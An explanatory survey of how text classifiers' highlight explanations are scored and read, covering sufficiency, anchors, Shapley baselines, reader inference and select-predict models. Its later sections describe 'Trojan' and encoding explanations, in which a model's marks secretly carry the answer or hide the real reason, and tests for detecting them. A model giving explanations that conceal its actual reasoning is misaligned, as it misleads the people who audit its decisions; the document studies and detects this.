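Some of the link with accuracy follows from the formula. The score is the probability of the correct category on the full text minus its probability on the marked words alone. It can exceed 0.5 only if the first probability does, and in a two-category task that means the model is right. Likewise, a score below −0.5 means the model is wrong. Kamp and colleagues report these same thresholds for BERT on the argument task. The gap between 95% and 33% is therefore weaker evidence about context than it seems.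 The formula does not explain the whole link, because they measured sufficiency on the version of BERT trained without the marks, which can disagree with the version trained with them.

The new name still fits, since the formula compares the marked words with and without their context. It also fits the results for posts that several people had marked for hate speech. In all four models, marks that combined every annotator's choices scored lower than marks limited to words that all annotators had chosen. More marked words leave less context to have an effect, and marking the whole text would always give a score of zero. Scores also depend on the model. With the same human marks, overall scores were positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size.

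### Guarantees across many texts

The ERASER sufficiency score depends on a single altered text, which contains only the highlighted words. A sufficient reason in the full sense has to hold across all the alterations that the definition covers, and researchers in logic-based explanation try to prove that it does. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a sufficient reason as a set of the input's properties that guarantees the decision and contains no smaller set that also does. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that others call this a PI-explanation or an abductive explanation.

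Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, and two inputs that share one must receive the same decision. A proven reason is useful to a reader because it also applies to other inputs. In the headline example, however, the guarantee covers only texts made by deleting words. The model could still classify a longer headline as Sport if it contained "shares", "sponsor" and several more words about sport.

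A decision can have several sufficient reasons, but a highlight normally shows only one. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) offers no way to choose between them and acknowledges that reasons can become too long to understand when the input has many parts. It also shows that ruling out impossible inputs can shorten the explanation. Suppose "shares" never appears in a headline without "sponsor". "Shares" alone is then a sufficient reason for Business, because every permitted text that keeps it also contains "sponsor". Adding such constraints can raise or lower the number of reasons, but it never makes the shortest reason longer.

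Proofs are harder for neural networks that process text. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues developed a method for texts of up to 100 words. It searches for the set of words that minimizes a chosen measure, such as length, and keeps the prediction fixed when the numbers representing the other words in the model change within set limits. Users can also require or forbid particular words in the explanation, which helps them check whether a prediction depends on a term that should be irrelevant.

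Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the absolute guarantee with a high probability. Their method looks for a set of words A, called an anchor, that satisfies

P(m(z) = m(x)) ≥ 0.95

where z is a random variation of the text that keeps every word in A. This probability is the anchor's precision. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad", because a model that sees both words almost always answers "positive". The method estimates precision by running the model on samples, so the 0.95 threshold itself holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence. Among the anchors that pass, it prefers those that apply to more texts, which in practice usually means shorter ones.

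An anchor supports the prediction that similar texts containing these words will almost always get the same output. It does not support a but-for claim. Ribeiro and colleagues state that if one of the words is missing, the reader does not know what the model will do. The anchor also does not cover most other texts. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) gives the example of a positive restaurant review with the anchor "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". Its precision is 0.97, but only 12% of the reviews in the dataset contain all four words.

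Suppose the random variations of the inputs to the invented classifiers remove each word outside the anchor with a probability of one half. "Shares" alone has a precision of 0.5, because the output is Business only when "sponsor" remains, while the two words together have a precision of 1. In the review, "superb" and "wonderful" each have a precision of 1, so both meet the threshold and the method could return either.

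Now suppose the review has five words of praise, each worth 2 points. All five disappear in only 1 of 32 variations, so the output stays positive in about 97% of them. Even "the" would then qualify as an anchor. The idealised version of the algorithm that Lopardo and colleagues analyse would still choose a word of praise, because it picks the most precise of equally short anchors. They also prove that an anchor can leave out a word because it is repeated, even when the classifier follows a simple rule that depends on that word. If the word occurs often enough, the random changes will almost always leave at least one copy in place.

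### Deleting words or replacing them

Each of these claims compares the actual text with altered versions, so whether it holds depends on how the text is altered. *Anchors* describes replacing words outside the anchor with random words of the same part of speech, with similar words more likely. Lopardo and colleagues found that the released software instead replaces each of those words, by default, with the placeholder "UNK" with a probability of one half. For a classifier that relies on word counts, this amounts to deletion. A precision of 0.97 can therefore mean that the prediction usually survives missing words or that it usually survives substituted ones, depending on the method. Lopardo and colleagues report that their results also held when BERT supplied the replacement words, so the difference may often be small.

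In the headline example, whether "sponsor" is a but-for cause of the Business label depends on whether the word is deleted or replaced. Deleting it changes the output to World, so by that comparison it is a but-for cause. But suppose "investor" also adds 2 points to Business. Replacing "sponsor" with "investor" then leaves Business at 3.5 and World at 3, so the output stays the same and "sponsor" is not a but-for cause.

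Replacement can also add words to a sufficient reason. Suppose other nouns can replace the unmarked ones, and the only new noun that affects any score is "coach", which adds 1 to Sport. "Shares" and "sponsor" no longer guarantee the decision, because "Coach says club sponsor sold shares" gets 4 points for Sport and 3.5 for Business. The minimal sufficient reason is now "shares", "sponsor" and "minister". "Minister" adds nothing to Business and supports World. It is included only because "coach" could otherwise take its place. Most readers who saw it highlighted would probably conclude that the classifier associates ministers with business news.

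Kamp and colleagues compared removing the unmarked words with masking them. Across tasks, the average sufficiency scores from the two procedures correlated at 0.94 for BERT and 0.83 for Pythia, a model that processes text from left to right. The choice seems to matter little for such averages, though scores for individual texts could differ. Because a mask has no meaning of its own, this comparison does not test what happens when one word replaces another, such as "coach" for "minister".

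Removing a token from a language model's input also changes how much the model attends to the remaining tokens. Huang and Chan therefore distinguish tests that let the model recalculate its attention weights from tests that hold them at their original values. Recalculating the weights shows what the model would do with the altered text, while holding them fixed comes closer to isolating what the token contributed to the original decision.

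A sufficient reason also depends on how large a change to the input is permitted. *VeriX* (2022), which presents a method for computing explanations with formal guarantees, describes two extremes. If no permitted change to the input can alter the decision, the minimal sufficient reason is empty and there is nothing to highlight. If a permitted change to any single part can alter it, the explanation is the entire input. The same decision on the same text could therefore produce no highlighting or highlight every word, depending on a limit that the highlight does not show.

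## The comparison and the intention that readers fill in

A highlight doesn't show the altered texts it is based on or how the model represented the marked words. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that readers fill in both, much as they would when explaining what a person did. Readers who guess wrong will expect the wrong behaviour from the model on other texts.

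### How people explain what an actor did

The argument starts from a simplified version of Bertram Malle's categories. People explain behaviour by looking for an actor, which is anything they take to have a view of the world and to act on that view. They then distinguish three factors. Suppose a man robs a bank because he needs money for medical treatment, and succeeds because the alarm is faulty. His need for money is his *internal representation* of the situation. The illness is a *representation cause*, because without it he would not have needed the money. The faulty alarm is an *external cause*, because it helped the robbery succeed but did not affect what he wanted.

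Jacovi and colleagues apply these categories to a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris covers its camera, so the software misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h and drives at 50. A bump that the car could not detect then throws it off the road. The internal representation consists of a speed limit of 50 and a rule to stay within it. The sign, the camera and the debris are representation causes. The bump is an external cause, because on a smooth road the software would still have misread the sign and driven too fast, but the car would not have crashed.

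People understand each of these causes by comparing what happened with a *contrast case*. The contrast case can be imaginary, such as the same drive with a clean camera, or real, such as last week's drive, when the camera was clean and the car kept to 20. Lipton's comparison of Elmo today with Elmo yesterday used a real one.

In the first version of the paper, Jacovi and colleagues wrote that a reader would understand the car to "believe" that the limit was 50 and to "desire" to drive at that speed. In the final version, they referred to representations instead and noted that talk of beliefs and desires might encourage people to treat machines too much like humans.

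Readers may attribute intentions to a model, as Heider and Simmel's viewers did to cardboard shapes. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ehsan and others in which both computer science students and people without that training credited AI systems with human-like thinking after reading explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language. Someone who opens a highlighted second-hand textbook may suppose that the previous owner marked definitions, passages that were easy to forget, or claims to check later, and will read the marks differently in each case. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that readers of a model's highlights may similarly suppose that the model summarised the text before deciding, or that it was justifying a decision it had already made.

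Highlights rarely account for causes outside the model, because the scoring methods examine only the model. Those causes can still matter to the person affected. For example, if an office moves every message from a blocked sender to the spam folder, the words a tool highlights in such a message did not affect where it went.

### "Best Mexican I've ever had!"

Suppose a classifier labels a restaurant review as positive and a tool highlights "Mexican". In the framework's terms, the tool has identified a representation cause, meaning that a change to this word would change how the classifier represents the review, and therefore its decision. The reader still has to guess which change would do this and what the word represented in the classifier.

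Jacovi and colleagues give two possible guesses about the intended comparison. A reader who thinks of countries compares the review with "Best Indian I've ever had!" and expects the classifier to be less positive about the Indian meal. A reader who thinks of kinds of food compares it with "Best fish I've ever had!" and expects the classifier's output to change, but expects no change with "Indian" because it also names a cuisine.

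Both could be wrong. The table gives the probability of "positive" from two invented classifiers.

| Review | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Best Mexican I've ever had! | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Best ___ I've ever had! | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Best Indian I've ever had! | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Best fish I've ever had! | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A method that blanks out words gives "Mexican" a score of 0.25 for classifier A and 0.01 for classifier B, so it would highlight the word only for A. But A treats the cuisines almost identically and does worse when any word is missing, while B rates Indian food much less positively. Someone checking for bias between cuisines would wrongly suspect A because of the highlight and wrongly trust B because there is none.

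Even a reader who knew the foil would not know how the model represented the word. Jacovi and colleagues mention a highlighted pronoun, which a reader may take as a signal of gender although the model uses it to identify the person it refers to. Suppose a model classifies "The surgeon smiled because she had finished" as "medicine", and a tool highlights "she". A reader who thinks the model associates women with medicine will expect "The pilot smiled because she had landed" to lean towards medicine too. If the model only used "she" to connect the smile and the finished work to the surgeon, the word will not make the pilot sentence lean that way.

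Jacovi and colleagues say they are describing how a fictional reader might understand each type of explanation. They did not test what real readers infer from "Mexican", so their analysis shows where readers have to guess but not which guesses are common.

### The comparisons inside the scores

Readers guess at a foil, or comparison case, even though the scoring method has already used one. In the first version of the paper, Jacovi and colleagues point out that many methods use an average over many altered inputs as the foil.

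LIME, for example, can remove several words from the same copy of the text, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes, so a word's score depends partly on copies that are missing other words too. In the earlier review with "superb" and "wonderful", removing "superb" lowers the positive probability by 0.22 if "wonderful" is still there and by 0.46 if it is not. If every combination counted equally, the linear formula would give "superb" the average, 0.34. LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, which pulls the score down towards 0.22, but the score still depends partly on copies without "wonderful", which the reader has never seen. Because LIME picks the words to remove at random, the mix of copies also varies, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME is known to give unstable results across repeated runs.

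For gradient methods, Jacovi and colleagues describe the foil as an average over small amounts of noise. This fits methods that average gradients over many noisy copies of the input, but a plain gradient uses a single, vanishingly small shift. A reader can look at a slightly noisier version of a photograph, but noise in text changes the list of numbers that represents "Mexican", and the result usually does not correspond to any word. The reader then has no sentence to put after "rather than".

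Shapley values have a more explicit foil. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, write the model's output f(x) as

f(x) = E(f(x)) + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

where E(f(x)) is the model's average output and φᵢ is the score of part i of the input. The scores together answer the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" People rarely want to know this. If half of all reviews get a probability near 0 and the other half near 1, the average is about 0.5, and there may be no review that gets 0.5.

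An alternative is to compare the input with a particular reference input. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much depends on this choice. One of their examples is a model that recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are male and good at lifting. It gives a score of 1 to a man who lifts well, and 0 to anyone who lacks either property. His Shapley values under their definition are:

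| Compared with | Credit for being male | Credit for lifting |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who lifts well | 1 | 0 |
| A man who lifts badly | 0 | 1 |
| A woman who lifts badly | 0.5 | 0.5 |

KernelSHAP, a widely used method, averages over the whole pool of applicants. In the example, 10% are women who lift badly, 40% are men who lift badly, and 50% are men who lift well, for whom there is no difference to explain. Credit for being male is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and credit for lifting is 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. The model requires both properties equally, but lifting gets nine times the credit because most applicants are men. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could easily conclude that there was little.

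Choosing a single reference makes the question clear, but the scores still do not measure the effect of changing one feature. Compared with a woman who lifts badly, being male gets 0.5, yet the successful applicant's score would have dropped by 1 if he had been a woman. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging over every possible contrast is a sensible summary, since people find some contrasts much more meaningful than others.

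For text, the reference might be an empty string, which Merrick and Taly call a typical baseline for classifying sentiment. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also list zeros, the average input, examples from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence. Comparing a review with an empty string shows the effect of everything in the review, while comparing it with a paraphrase shows only the effect of its wording. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no such method is free of assumptions, and they want studies to report the reference along with the heat map.

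Experts can misread these scores too. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what a Shapley-value analysis represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release.

### A formula for the reader's guess

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, take a more quantitative approach. They propose that people expect an AI system to decide as they would themselves, and then revise this expectation by comparing its explanation with the one they would have given. The theory is about heat maps on images. If x is an image, e the heat map and c a category, the probability that a reader gives to the system having chosen c is

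P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ_c′ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

This is Bayes' rule. P(c | x) is what the reader expected before seeing the heat map, and the sum runs over c and its alternatives. The other term, p(e | c, x), measures how likely the reader would be to produce this heat map as a justification for c. If e_c is the map that the reader would draw for c, then

p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ[1 − sim(e, e_c)])

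The similarity, sim, is the cosine similarity of the two maps. It is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. The number λ, which the researchers fit to the data, determines how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps diverge. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalization, which states that the more different two things seem, the less people extend what they know about one to the other. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) reports support for the law from 605,019 human judgments about natural images.

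With two categories, a and b, the formula simplifies to

odds of a after the heat map = odds of a before × exp(λ[sim(e, e_a) − sim(e, e_b)])

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the system labelled an image "toaster" and a 40% chance that it chose "quill". The heat map has a similarity of 0.3 to the reader's own map for a toaster and 0.8 to their map for a quill, and λ is 5. The odds of "quill" rise from 0.67 to about 8, which is a probability of 89%.

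To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 images that a neural network had classified, 30 of them correctly. For each image, participants saw two labels, one of them correct, and chose the one they thought the network had given. A control group of 41 saw only the images, while another 46 people also saw heat maps. The researchers used the control group's answers as the prior. To estimate the maps people would draw themselves, they asked 65 further participants to outline the regions important for the correct label and 72 to outline those for the other label.

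The control group expected the network to be right 73% of the time, although it was right on only about a third of the images. This fits the idea that people project their own judgment onto the system. Heat maps increased correct predictions of the network's label by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, and reduced them slightly when it was right. The heat maps made predictions worse on 33 of the 89 images.

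The theory's predictions for each image correlated strongly with how often participants matched the network (Spearman's ρ = 0.86). That analysis was not preregistered, and the account of how people read heat maps does not explain all of the correlation, because the formula starts from the control group's answers to the same images. In a more informative, preregistered comparison, the full formula predicted the answers for held-out images better than the control group's answers alone did (p = 0.006), so including the comparison with people's own drawings improves the predictions. The full formula also did better than a version that compared the maps pixel by pixel, though by a smaller margin (p = 0.02).

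The drawings are an imperfect measure of what readers would mark. One group enclosed the object, while the other enclosed what they believed "the robot" had attended to. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people in the first group because their drawings differed too much from the consensus. This was meant to remove careless participants, but it may also have removed people who would have read the heat maps differently.

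Yang and colleagues say that applying the theory to text needs further research. One difficulty is that the formula compares a highlight only with the reasons the reader would have given. In the review, most people would probably mark "Best" to justify "positive", and might find nothing to mark for "negative". A highlight on "Mexican" overlaps with neither, so both similarities are 0 and the formula leaves the reader's expectation unchanged. A real reader would more likely suspect that the classifier was doing something odd, but the formula cannot represent that suspicion.

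The theory also addresses a narrower question than the framework of Jacovi and colleagues. It predicts which decision people will infer from an explanation, whereas someone reading a highlight usually knows the decision and wants to know why the model made it. But in both accounts, readers use their own way of thinking to fill in what an explanation leaves out, and the experiment gives some evidence that people do this with images.

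### Whether the reader's belief survives new cases

Jacovi and colleagues consider an explanation successful if it gives the reader a *coherent* belief about the model, one that the model's behaviour in other cases does not contradict. The reader who thought that the classifier distinguished between cuisines could try the review with "Indian". If the output stays the same, this contradicts the belief and the reader needs a new one. Jacovi and colleagues see explaining as a process of repeated correction, so they do not treat this as a failure of the explanation. They recommend tools for testing contrast cases, and explanations that state the contrast and the model's representation from the start.

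Their definition does not require the explanation to be correct. They regard faithfulness as useful but not necessary, because nobody has a complete record of a complicated model's reasoning to check an explanation against, and an explanation that is both completely faithful and readable is probably impossible. People also accept explanations from one another without any guarantee that they are correct. One can still check whether the belief leads to wrong expectations, so Jacovi and colleagues propose to call an explanation "correct enough" if a sufficient search finds no contradiction. They leave open how much searching is sufficient, and expect the answer to depend on the use and perhaps on regulators.

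One objection is that a coherent belief can still be false, as one of their own examples shows. A model classifies a photograph of a cat as showing a carnivore, and the explanation given is that the model detected whiskers. The reader assumes that the cat's whiskers were the cause, but the model had mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. As long as every test photograph shows a cat in long grass, nothing contradicts the reader's belief. A photograph of grass without whiskers would, but a reader who doesn't suspect the grass has little reason to try one.

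Jacovi and colleagues could reply that this search was too narrow. A better one would indeed expose the error, but readers choose tests based on what they already believe. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that agrees with one's view, matters a great deal here because the standard depends on how well people search. The paper mentions it only as a subject for future work.

If two accounts of a model predict the same output for every input, testing more inputs cannot show which is true. A developer may still need to know this before changing part of the model. Jacovi and colleagues intend coherence to cover more than outputs, and they treat tests of whether people can predict a model's decisions as a special case of coherence. Evidence from inside the model could therefore also contradict an account, but few readers of a highlight can obtain it.

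The earlier proposal by Jacovi and Goldberg kept the requirement that explanations be faithful and added that they must fit what readers assume. This approach is safer for anyone disputing a single decision. A student whose essay a detector has flagged usually cannot run the detector on hundreds of variations, and a belief about the detector that predicts its verdicts on other essays may still be wrong about this one.

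## Faithful highlights that mislead, and the proposal to match explanation to reader

Someone disputing a single decision needs to know how the model reached it. Select-predict models seem to show this by highlighting the words that a selector passes to a predictor. Researchers accept these highlights as faithful because the predictor receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithful highlights can still mislead readers. The highlights show which words reached the predictor, but not why the selector picked them or what the predictor took from them.

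### Marks that carry the answer

Suppose a developer trains an ordinary classifier on full restaurant reviews and builds it into a selector. The selector marks the first word if the classifier labels the review "positive" and the first two words if it labels the review "negative". In "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude", it marks "The soup". The predictor only has to learn that one marked word means "positive" and two mean "negative".

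Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) use this construction in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* to argue that the design does not make a model understandable. The predictor received only "The soup", and the model is as accurate as the classifier hidden inside it, but nobody can tell from those two words why the review counts as negative.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *Trojan explanation*, meaning one that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. The information can be encoded in the pattern of marks, as it is here, or in some arbitrary feature of the marked words, such as commas for one category and full stops for another. The predictor can also treat one category as a default, choosing it whenever nothing in the marked text points to another.

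Training can produce such codes without anyone planning them, because it rewards the two components for accurate answers and few marks, and a code achieves both. In a text of 20 tokens, the position of a single mark can signal any of 20 categories. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove more generally that if the input fully determines the category and has at least as many parts as there are categories, the best solution under the usual training objective marks at most one part. They also trained L2X, an existing method that learns a selector and a predictor together, to mark one pixel in each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor identified 96% of the digits correctly. A single pixel's brightness reveals very little about a digit, so the predictor must have relied mostly on the pixel's position.

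In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether text models' highlights contained this sort of information. They took the masks from trained select-predict models and trained another classifier to predict each model's decision from the ones and zeros, without the words. In a second test, the classifier received ten counts from the highlighted text, including the number of tokens, capital letters and commas. The table gives the percentage of decisions these classifiers predicted correctly. FRESH is a method that trains the selector and the predictor one after the other.

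| Information available | AG News (four topics) | IMDB (film reviews, two categories) | Elec (product reviews, two categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Mask from the model of Lei and colleagues | 41.4 | 69.1 | 60.8 |
| Mask from FRESH | 35.4 | 54.2 | 58.4 |
| Counts from the full text | 41.4 | 51.2 | 56.4 |
| Counts from text marked by the model of Lei and colleagues | 46.8 | 57.8 | 60.4 |
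| Counts from text marked by FRESH | 43.3 | 52.5 | 57.7 |

The masks did better than guessing in every test, though sometimes only slightly. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, masks from FRESH scored 52.2%, against 50% for guessing. The counts from the marked text also predicted decisions better than those from the full text.

These results show that the marks contained information about the decision, but not that any predictor used it. Marks can also reveal the decision when a selector picks only relevant words. For example, if complaints take up more of a review than praise does, negative reviews will have more marks. A mask also has one entry per token, so it reveals the text's length. That may matter on AG News, where simple counts from the full text predicted 41.4% of decisions without a selector, which makes 25% a low baseline. Length is a less likely explanation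 for the 69.1% on IMDB, because counts from the full text were barely better than guessing there.

Showing that a predictor relied on the pattern would require changing the pattern while keeping the words, then checking whether the output changed. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that nothing in the design prevents such reliance.

### Marks that hide the reason

A selector can also pass on words that look like a good reason and leave the real reason unmarked. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative and marks "disappointed".

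In their example, the selector had responded to "Iran", which was a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed" because people also write "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the output to positive. But the developers had trained the selector to imitate people's highlights, and people avoid giving a country as a reason for disliking a film. Training therefore favours a selector that bases its decision on "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *dominant selector*.

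The predictor relies on the selector's choice because the choice itself carries information about the label. Suppose 100 reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative. The selector, which reads the full text, marks the word in 55 of the negative reviews and 5 of the positive ones. When the predictor receives "disappointed", the review is therefore negative in 55 of 60 cases, or 92%, compared with 60% of all reviews that contain the word.

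Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this gap into a definition. Let y be the correct category, v a set of positions in the text, and a the words at those positions. E_v is 1 if the selector marks exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. A method of explanation is *encoding* if, for some of the highlights it produces,

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

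The left side is the probability of the category given the words and the fact that the selector chose them. The right side is the probability given the words alone. If position is ignored, the two sides for "disappointed" are 0.92 and 0.60. For "The soup" they might be 1 and roughly the overall share of negative reviews.

The definition also covers cases in which the marked part did matter. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is informative. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin level, mark the appropriate image and leave the level unmarked. The doctor then sees a relevant image marked, with no sign that the troponin level determined the choice.

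Puli and colleagues analyse a simple version with three yes-or-no inputs, a, b and c, each equally likely to be yes or no. The outcome has a 90% chance of matching a if c is yes, and of matching b if c is no. The selector marks a when c is yes and b when c is no. When it marks a, the outcome therefore has a 90% chance of matching a. Someone who knew only the value of a would put that chance at 70%, because the outcome depends on b half the time.

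A highlight is useless in a dispute if it hides how the decision was made. Jacovi and Goldberg compare two fictional models that both classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights enough of the review to serve as a summary. If a customer claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision, nobody can check that claim from the word "nice", because the selector may have responded to "sturdy" and then passed on a word that was bound to produce the same answer. The longer highlight seems to offer a better check only if the selector really was summarising the review.

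### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Select-predict models often make more mistakes than models of a similar design that read the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg compared the two, using published figures where possible, and found increases in errors ranging from 0% to 199%. The increase was 160% for the model of Lei and colleagues on one set of film reviews. At that rate, if a full-text model made 5 errors per 100 reviews, a select-predict model would make 13.

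Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people can mark the passages behind a decision without making worse decisions, so readers may expect the same of a model. Lost accuracy means that the highlight explains a weaker model than the developer could have built but, unlike a hidden code, it does not change what readers take from a particular highlight.

However, high accuracy does not show that the marks are sound. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a selector can create a false correlation in data that contained none. Full stops are about as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. But if the selector marks full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones, a marked full stop becomes a sign of a positive review. The predictor learns to use this sign, and its success reinforces the selector's choice of marks. In one example, which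 Liu and colleagues say they picked for effect, a model marked only a full stop in a beer review and correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance.

They tested the idea by training a selector to mark about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for choosing anything relevant. A predictor trained on these fragments predicted the beer's aroma with about 95% accuracy, while one trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little about aroma and that the first predictor had learned meaningless signs.

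That experiment is weaker evidence than the two figures suggest. The first predictor did much worse on reviews held back from training, so it may have memorised fragments. The selector's training did not reward marking positive and negative reviews differently. The 58% may also underestimate what the fragments contained, because the second predictor had never learned to make predictions from fragments.

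Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker, a second selector that looks for words in each review that will make the predictor give the wrong answer. If a predictor treats full stops as praise, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review. The attacks often succeeded on ordinary select-predict models. This is better evidence that the models use meaningless signs, though an attacker can also succeed by finding a real compliment in a negative review. When they trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, the success rate fell to about 50%. Because the training aims for such a fall, the lower rate does not by itself show that the highlights became more meaningful.

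The other evidence is that the repaired models' marks agreed better with people's marks. With about 10% of each review marked, the agreement score for beer appearance rose from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100. But the marks of a dominant selector that selects "disappointed" would also agree well with people's.

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that select-predict models still produce poor highlights when built on larger pretrained language models. One repair it lists is an additional predictor that reads the unhighlighted text, which discourages the selector from leaving useful words out. Zheng and colleagues argue that a selector could get around this kind of repair by highlighting all the relevant words and adding its usual code of one or two words at the start. Including the relevant words would even make the highlight look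 more reasonable.

### Testing for hidden codes

A predictor trained alongside a selector can learn the selector's code, so Jethani and colleagues proposed testing the marked parts with a model trained without the selector. Their method, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator on randomly chosen parts of each input and then gives it the parts that the selector marked. The evaluator should not learn to treat "The soup" as a sign of a bad review. If its accuracy is much lower than the original predictor's, the choice of parts probably encoded the answer.

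This test catches crude codes but can miss others. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score is not encoding. In practice, however, developers limit the number of marks, which may make that score unattainable. In the example with three inputs, suppose the selector may mark only one. If it uses c to choose whether to mark a or b, the evaluator can predict the outcome correctly 90% of the time. If it always marks c, the evaluator can only guess. The first selector gets the better score even though it is encoding and the second is not.

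*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that passing the EVAL-X test reveals little about how a model works. One of its methods took only a film review's predicted label from the model, then marked words statistically associated with that label. With 10 to 100 tokens marked, the evaluator's accuracy stayed within 10% of its accuracy on full reviews, so EVAL-X did not flag the marks.

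Puli and colleagues developed another test, STRIPE-X, which also measures how much the selection itself reveals about the category. They prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. Using it, they also found encoding in explanations that a large language model generated for the sentiment of film reviews, so the problem extends beyond models with a separate selector and predictor.

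### Aligned faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to a missing requirement. They start from a disagreement about a different type of model, the neural module network, which solves a problem by combining components named for their jobs. A diagram of the components accurately shows the order in which they run, but Subramanian and colleagues (2020) called such diagrams unfaithful when a component did something other than its name suggested. For example, if a component called "count" also filters out some of the items, the diagram is correct but readers will misunderstand it.

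The proposed requirement, *aligned faithfulness*, is that an explanation method be both faithful and *human-aligned*. A faithful method is human-aligned if the model also behaves as people assume when they see the explanation and attribute intentions to the model. A method is misaligned if readers extract causes from the explanation in a different way from how it conveys them. With "The soup", the number of marked words conveys the answer, but readers look for it in the meaning of the words.

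Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that developers should first work out what readers expect of each step in a model's decision, and then build a model that has to behave that way. This is because developers can choose the steps but not what people will assume about them. Jacovi and Goldberg see informal attempts at this in earlier work, such as Lei and colleagues' preference for short, continuous highlights.

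Alignment is different from plausibility, and a highlight can have either without the other. Marking "disappointed" in the film review is plausible but misaligned, because most people would accept the word as a reason for a negative label and be wrong about what the model did. The mark on "Posting" in the newsgroup message is aligned if readers correctly understand that the word pushed the classifier towards "Atheism", even though it is an implausible reason for that label.

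Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Whoever offers an explanation may want to persuade, but the person receiving it wants to understand the decision and does not need to be convinced that it was right. Readers who understand the steps behind a decision can judge for themselves whether those steps were sensible.

### Eight claims a reader might attach to a highlight

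To apply their definition, Jacovi and Goldberg needed to know what readers assume. They listed eight claims that a highlight might suggest and sorted them into two readings.

| | Claim | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The marked text supports the decision | Evidence |
| 2 | The model picked the marked text after deciding | Evidence |
| 3 | The marked text is sufficient for the decision | Evidence and summary |
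| 4 | The model picked the marked text without regard to the decision | Summary |
| 5 | The model picked the marked text before deciding | Summary |
| 6 | The marked text includes all the information behind the decision | Summary |
| 7 | The pattern of marks alone is enough for the predictor to decide | Neither |
| 8 | The marked text explains nothing | Neither |

On the summary reading, the marks are a shortened version of the text, like notes a student takes before knowing the exam questions. On the evidence reading, they are support chosen after the model has made a decision from the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg consider both readings reasonable, but they think readers are unlikely to assume either of the last two claims, which describe what happens in the failures.

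The two readings justify different objections. Suppose the book holder gets a positive label and "expensive" is not highlighted. A reader who takes the highlighted words as a summary can object that the model ignored the price, but a reader who takes them as evidence cannot, because evidence for a decision does not have to include what counted against it.

A select-predict model does not guarantee any of the six claims that Jacovi and Goldberg think readers might reasonably make. If the model works as its designers intended, the selector picks words before there is any decision. The words also don't have to support the decision, because a fair summary of a mixed review includes complaints even when the label is positive.

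Jacovi and Goldberg describe a model as predict-select-predict if its selector has already reached a hidden decision before choosing which words to highlight. The evidence reading is no safer for such a model, because the highlighted words may be unrelated to what led to that decision. The summary reading also fails, because the selector picked "disappointed" as a result of having already decided on "negative", and the highlights leave out "Iran".

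Highlights can also mislead readers about sufficiency, even though the predictor did reach its decision from the marked words alone. In the example with 100 reviews, "disappointed" justifies a confident "negative" only when the selector sends it. A reader who thinks the word itself is sufficient will expect other reviews that contain it to be negative, but 40 of the 100 are not.

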